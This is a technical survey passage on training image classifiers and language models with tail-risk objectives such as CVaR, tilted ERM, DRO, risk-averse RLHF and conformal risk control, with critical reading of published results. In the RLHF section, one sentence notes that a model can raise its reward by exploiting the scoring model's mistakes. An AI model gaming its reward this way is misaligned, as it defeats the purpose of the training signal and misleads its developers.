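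Training the model and the threshold together avoids this gap, because the minibatch gradients are then unbiased for the full objective. If the network's loss is smooth, the joint objective for CVaR is weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of the squared parameters would make it convex. Damek Davis and Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy proved in 2019 that stochastic gradient steps on such functions come close to a nearly stationary point after about 1/ε⁴ steps, where ε is the tolerance. Networks with ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero, do not strictly meet the smoothness condition.

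Jikai Jin and colleagues proved a similar rate in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) for objectives with a penalty on divergence, and for a smoothed CVaR. With these penalties the gradients can be arbitrarily large, so their method takes steps of fixed length along an average of recent gradients, however large any example's weight is.

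## Neural networks and language models trained for tail risk, from 2020

Theory guarantees little about the result of training a neural network on a risk measure, so the case for doing it has to come from experiments. In a convincing experiment, the tail measure is chosen before training and the risk-averse model is compared with an equally carefully tuned ERM model, but few published experiments meet both conditions.

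### Image classifiers

Leqi and colleagues illustrated the effect of minimising conditional value at risk (CVaR) by fitting two logistic regression models to points on a plane from two classes. The ERM model's predicted probabilities ranged widely between 0 and 1, and its loss was very large on a few points. The model that minimised CVaR at α = 0.05 predicted about 0.5 everywhere, so every loss was near log 2, or 0.69, but the probabilities contained almost no information about the class. The same happens when every input is identical and the labels are unpredictable.

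Leqi and colleagues then trained VGG-16, a deep image network, on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs. The four objectives were the mean loss, CVaR at 0.05 and at 0.7, and the human risk with a = 0.3 and b = 0.4. Over five runs, each objective generally fell on both training and test images. They also tracked all four measures for the network trained on mean cross-entropy, and found that lowering the mean did not necessarily lower CVaR at 0.05. They did not quantify how much CVaR training improved the test tail compared with ERM.

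Their audit of five ImageNet classifiers concerned evaluation only, since all five were standard pretrained models. Subtracting each mean from the mean plus half the variance, and doubling the result, gives the variances of the losses:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean loss | Variance of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 1.28 | 6.2 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 1.26 | 7.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 1.25 | 8.2 |
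| ShuffleNet | 69.4% | 1.36 | 10.7 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 1.83 | 25.2 |

Inception and GoogLeNet differ by a quarter of a point in accuracy and by a factor of four in variance. The audit also reports CVaR at 0.05, which the caption defines as the average of the worst 5% of losses. These figures do not help to compare the tails, because they are just the means divided by 0.95. Inception's is 1.925, against a mean of 1.829. If its worst 5% of losses averaged only 1.925, nearly all its losses would have to be about the same size, which is impossible with a variance of 25.

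### Tilted training on rare classes

Researchers proposed tilted ERM in 2020 and tested it on several problems. On handwritten fours and nines, with one digit extremely rare, training at t = 100 was at least as accurate as specialised methods for imbalanced data, one of which needed a balanced validation set and three gradient calculations per step. On credit records compressed to a few dimensions, they compared the loss for people with more and less education. Setting t = 10 narrowed the gap between the two groups, and t = 200 nearly closed it.

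Their most informative experiment combined rare classes with wrong labels in HIV-1, a biological dataset. They used two-level tilted risk, with a tilt of −2 within each class to give less weight to examples that looked mislabelled, and a positive tilt across classes to give more weight to the class with the higher loss. The table shows accuracy on the rare class, then overall accuracy, in per cent. The ratios are the size of the rare class relative to the common one. They shuffled 30% of the labels for the last two columns.

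| Method | 1:4 | 1:20 | 1:4, shuffled labels | 1:20, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.2 / 93.4 | 50.3 / 88.8 | 65.6 / 91.1 | 24.0 / 83.1 |
| Variance-based DRO | 84.4 / 93.9 | 62.2 / 90.6 | 63.4 / 90.7 | 5.1 / 79.2 |
| Focal loss | 83.4 / 93.7 | 80.6 / 91.8 | 63.8 / 90.7 | 56.5 / 89.0 |
| Two-level tilted ERM | 84.0 / 93.7 | 83.6 / 92.1 | 85.2 / 92.4 | 77.8 / 90.0 |

The DRO method uses the χ² ball of Duchi and Namkoong. It beat ERM on the rare class when the labels were clean, but with shuffled labels at 1:20 it got almost every rare example wrong. Presumably, mislabeled examples had filled the tail, and the objective had no way to separate them from the rare class.

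Accuracy on the rare class is a natural tail measure, and the researchers tuned the competing methods. But plain ERM does not adjust for class imbalance, so the gap between it and tilted ERM overstates the benefit of tilting. Focal loss, a modified cross-entropy that emphasises hard examples, came within three points of tilted ERM on clean data. Tilted ERM's advantage is much larger with wrong labels, and it depends on knowing each example's class and choosing a different tilt for each degree of imbalance (0.1 at 1:4 and 50 at 1:20).

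In Holland's later comparison on standard image datasets, t = 0, which is the ordinary average loss, gave the best validation accuracy every time. The rare-class results are therefore no evidence that tilting helps when the classes are roughly balanced and the goal is overall accuracy.

### Which text to weight in pretraining

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining is ordinary supervised learning. The loss on each prediction is the cross-entropy of the token that came next, and the usual objective is the average loss over a huge collection of text. Much of the upper tail of the losses comes from tokens that nobody could predict, such as a stranger's surname, so the problem of noisy labels arises on a very large scale.

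The best-known use of DRO in pretraining avoids part of this problem by measuring loss against a reference model. In DoReMi, which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, the opponent chooses weights on whole domains, such as web pages or code, and tries to maximise the excess loss:

excess loss = loss of the model being trained − loss of the reference model

Suppose the model has a loss of 3.0 on web pages, where the reference has 2.9, and a loss of 1.5 on code, where the reference has 1.0. An opponent who maximised plain loss would choose web pages, but DoReMi's opponent chooses code, where there is more left to learn. Subtracting the reference loss serves the same purpose as the subtraction in minimax regret, with the reference model used in place of the best model in the class. According to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), DoReMi finds the weights with a proxy model of 280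 million parameters, and tDRO uses the same relative loss for fine-tuning.

DoReMi averages the opponent's weights over the whole run and uses the result to set each domain's share of the large model's training data. The large model can then train on the plain average loss. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that noisy loss signals make the weights oscillate substantially, so finding a stable mixture may take a large fraction of the pretraining text. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports similar instability when a model learns to imitate several others, and adds tools from robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values, to the worst-case objective.

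*ESLM* (2025) applies the idea to single tokens, using CVaR or value at risk to select which ones count in each training step. The experiments trained 774-million-parameter models with a fixed amount of computation. In three comparisons, selecting tokens by the CVaR of their loss changed average benchmark accuracy by −0.35, −0.17 and +0.74 percentage points relative to ordinary training. Selecting by value at risk on the entropy of the predictions, a measure of the model's uncertainty, changed it by +0.27, +0.03 and +0.73 points. The standard errors on individual benchmarks were roughly 0.5 to 1.3 points, and each score was the best seen during training. These differences are too small to establish a gain, and average accuracy does not measure tail performance.

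Researchers do not even agree on which direction to weight. According to *DataFlex* (2026), Sow and colleagues gave larger weights to samples with higher loss and reported faster convergence and better overall performance. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) does the opposite with a method called LARE, which gives each domain a weight proportional to

1/√(recent average loss)

and scales the weights so that they average one over all tokens. If two domains have losses of 2.0 and 0.5 and the first supplies seven-eighths of the tokens, their weights are 0.89 and 1.78. In a test on general-knowledge text and mathematics mixed at 7:1, the weights settled at a ratio between about 1:2 and 1:3, and the model was competitive with one trained at a fixed ratio of 1:2. Lowering the weight of high-loss text makes sense if its loss is high mainly because it is unpredictable.

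Whether it is better to emphasise or discount high losses may also change during training. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) argues that median cross-entropy can track a language model's quality better than the mean. Its case study of Qwen models suggests the informative part of the loss distribution moves from the middle early in training to the upper tail later. That would fit Tyo and Lipton's finding on images that CVaR training works better after a period of ordinary ERM.

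### Fine-tuning on fixed examples

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on smaller, more specialised datasets. These datasets may contain example answers, or pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Both are still supervised learning, because the examples do not change as the model learns.

Fitting the worst training examples better does not guarantee better results on new ones. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) limits the loss on each training example instead of the average loss, which is similar to minimising the largest loss. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of training pairs on which the model favoured the better answer was 5% higher than with other methods. The method changed the tail of the training losses, but the distributions of test losses were almost identical.

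Other work reweights known groups. *RobustDebias* (2026) replaces ERM with group DRO when fine-tuning models that fill in masked words, using groups such as sentences that mention gender or religion.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, put the risk measure somewhere else entirely. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for learning from marked pairs. Let u measure how much more the new model has raised the probability of the better answer than that of the worse one, relative to a reference model. DPO minimises the average of −log σ(u), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Zhang and colleagues minimise

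−log σ(u − aδ)

where a is a fixed weight and δ is the amount by which the model's drift from the reference along the worse answer exceeds its drift along the better one.

To measure drift, they take every possible next token z at each position and compare its probability under the two models:

log [π_ref(z)/π(z)]

The relative entropy is the mean, under the reference model, of the log ratio of the reference model's probability to the new model's. Zhang and colleagues replace this mean with CVaR or the tilted risk. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The log ratios are −0.10 and 2.30, so the relative entropy is 0.14, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 2.30. The risk measure penalises a model for giving very low probability to a token that the reference model sometimes produces. It gives no extra weight to difficult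 prompts or bad answers.

Zhang and colleagues reported less drift than competing methods, with similar or better accuracy at telling which answer people preferred. They also compared written answers with those of a GPT-4 model, adjusting for length. Their best version won 55.7% of the time, against 52.2% for the corresponding risk-neutral method and 44.7% for DPO. The judge, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, rated the answers of Pythia models with at most 2.8 billion parameters above those of GPT-4 more than half the time, which suggests that it judged quality poorly. All these measures are averages, so they do not show whether the method makes the worst answers less bad.

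### Training on a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, and a second model trained on human judgements scores each one with a reward. Standard RLHF maximises the average of

G = reward − β log [π(answer)/π_ref(answer)]

where the last term discourages drift from a reference model. The risk measures carry over if −G plays the part of the loss, so that CVaR at level α concerns the lowest fraction α of scores.

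In supervised learning, an example with an unpredictable label stays in the tail whatever the model does, whereas a model that writes its own answers can learn to stop writing bad ones. But those answers are scored by another model, and training can raise the score by exploiting the scoring model's mistakes.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, updated the model using only the lowest-scoring answers in each batch. They began with the whole batch, so that the model could learn what good answers look like, then shrank the selection at a constant rate to a fraction α of the batch. They set ρ = 0.95, so the selection was at α only for the last 5% of training.

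GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, or other texts without toxicity. The table shows average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Plain RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
| Jigsaw comments | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
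| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |
| Film reviews, GPT-J (one run) | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are several times the variation between runs. On film reviews, the difference is about twice its standard error. Perplexity worsened, rising from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2, or about 0.07 in cross-entropy, and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Perplexity here is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word on a fixed set of positive reviews. Lower values of α gave higher rewards and higher perplexity.

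This tail consists of prompts that scored badly before any model continued them. It does not depend on the trained model, so the comparison is fair. But it excludes the worst answers to ordinary prompts, so it does not show how bad the worst answers are.

Chaudhary and colleagues also reported higher scores than plain RLHF over all prompts. A model trained with an objective that ignores most of the batch should not get a higher average reward than one trained to maximise that average, unless the plain RLHF model had not finished learning or had stayed closer to the reference model. The risk-averse model's higher perplexity fits the latter explanation. Plain RLHF with a weaker penalty on drift might have closed some of the gap, but the comparison does not test this.

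In one example, the higher-scoring continuation reversed the review's negative tone. The review called a film awful and its plot stupid, and broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which scored 0.69, while plain RLHF produced a muddled continuation that scored −1.50.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution after training. A small network turns α into weights on five sets of parameter adjustments, and another network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and each α. These additions increased the parameter count by 1% and training time by about 8%.

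Liu and colleagues also compute CVaR over a different tail. They take the worst fraction α of answers to each prompt and then average over prompts, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues rank the answers to all prompts together. A prompt that always gets a mediocre answer can fill the tail under the pooled ranking. Liu and colleagues' definition counts every prompt equally, and its tail contains the worst answers the model samples for each one.

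They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at levels in between. The table shows two of these levels for Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. The scores are CVaRs of harmlessness and positive sentiment, and higher is better. The rows with a fixed α use Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

| Training | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 | Sentiment, α = 0.2 | Sentiment, α = 0.8 |
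|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Separate model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The adjustable model nearly matches separate models trained for each level. On harmlessness, though, the model trained at α = 0.1 is almost as good at both levels, and the differences are well within the standard deviation of about 0.2. Choosing α after training gains almost nothing on that task, since extreme caution barely lowers performance. On sentiment, the model trained at α = 0.1 does worse at α = 0.8, scoring 0.79 against 0.90, although the standard deviations are also between 0.2 and 0.26.

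The baselines were untrained models and other risk-averse models, and did not include plain RLHF. The closest substitute is the model trained at α = 0.9. It does much worse at α = 0.2, which suggests that the choice of objective matters for the tail. But on harmlessness at α = 0.8, it also does worse than the model trained at α = 0.1, even though 0.9 is much closer to 0.8. That suggests some of the difference comes from how well each model trained.

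Liu and colleagues measured harmlessness with the same scorer that had supplied the training signal, so they also used another language model, Gemma 4, to rate the answers for safety. On the harmlessness task, Gemma 4 preferred the separate models to the adjustable one in 52% to 56% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues also ran experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, which is larger but still small compared with the leading models of 2026.

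Another approach adds a constraint on harm and leaves the reward objective alone. Some earlier methods limit the expected cost of the answers, where cost is a harmfulness score, so that very safe answers can compensate for a few very harmful ones. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. In its strict form, their constraint requires

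P(cost > r) ≤ P(cost > r under the reference model), for every r

No distortion risk can rise when these probabilities fall, so a model that satisfies this constraint is no riskier than the reference under any distortion risk. Developers can choose how much the tail matters by weighting the quantiles differently. The guarantee is relative to the reference, so if the reference model has a bad tail, the trained model can have one too.

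CVaR can also serve a goal unrelated to risk aversion. In *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, Gamage, Gu and colleagues (2026) wanted models that simulate floods and market crashes as often as they really happen. They penalise the squared difference between the CVaR of the simulated data and that of the real data, where CVaR averages the size of the most extreme points. The penalty treats producing too few extremes the same as producing too many. Across seven models and four datasets, this reduced errors in the tail by a factor of 9.8 on average.

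### Controlling the tail after training

A team can also train with ERM and then limit the risk by adjusting how it uses the predictions. Conformal risk control does this with a single setting λ. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, explain the method and extend it to tail risk. Suppose a model gives each pixel of a medical image a probability of being tumour, and the software marks every pixel above λ. The loss L(λ) is the fraction of tumour pixels it misses, which never falls as λ rises. The procedure needs N labelled images that played no part in training, and a number B that no loss can exceed. It chooses the largest λ for which

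[B + L₁(λ) + … + L_N(λ)]/(N + 1) ≤ c

where c is the limit on the expected loss. The term B stands in for the unknown loss on the next image. If that loss were known, the same rule applied to all N + 1 images would allow a λ at least as large. Any of the N + 1 images is equally likely to be the next one, so the expected loss on it at that larger λ would be at most c. The smaller λ cannot make it worse. The argument needs no assumption about the model, but it does need the next image to come from the same source as the others.

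To control an optimised certainty equivalent, Yeh and colleagues replace each loss L with η + φ(L − η), and B with η + φ(B − η), for a threshold η chosen on separate data. The transformed loss still never falls as λ rises. The risk is the minimum of the expected transformed loss over η, so keeping that expectation below c at any fixed η also keeps the risk below c. For CVaR, a small α makes the term that replaces B very large. With losses between 0 and 1, α = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the procedure needs at least 199 images even if the model makes no mistakes on them.

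Meeting the limit can make the predictions much worse in other ways. In a test on images of gut polyps, keeping the average share of missed polyp pixels to 1% meant wrongly marking up to 80% of healthy pixels. Yeh and colleagues therefore built the control step into training. They split each minibatch in two, use one half to find λ, and compute the false alarms on the other half. The gradient includes the parameters' effect on λ. In this problem λ equals the predicted probability of one pixel, so its gradient is the gradient of that prediction.

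All the models kept the average share of missed pixels within the limits of 1%, 5% and 10%. Training with the control step reduced false alarms by 23% to 42% on average. The baselines included a model fine-tuned with cross-entropy before the same control was applied, so the gain did not come from fine-tuning alone. However, the limits applied to an average rather than a tail.

Their second experiment did limit CVaR. A battery operator predicts electricity prices, decides when to charge and discharge, and scales those decisions by λ to limit financial losses. Yeh and colleagues set limits of 2, 5 and 10 on the average of the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of losses, and compared three models that met them. Fine-tuning the ERM model on the operator's objective before applying the control step did not improve average performance over applying the same step to the original ERM model. Building the control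 into training improved average performance by 7.2% to 22.6%.

This comparison comes closest to fixing the tail measure in advance and giving the baseline a fair chance. ERM followed by a control step was enough to limit the tail, and training with the limit in mind reduced the limit's harm to average performance. The control was also cautious, with a measured CVaR of about 1.6 against a limit of 2 on the worst 10% of losses. The guarantee depends on the upper bound B, which Yeh and colleagues set at 100λ because no loss in their training and validation data had exceeded it. A price spike larger than any in those data could break the guarantee.

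*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the same kind of control to language models. Such methods do not change the model's parameters, so a developer can use them on a model that someone else trained.
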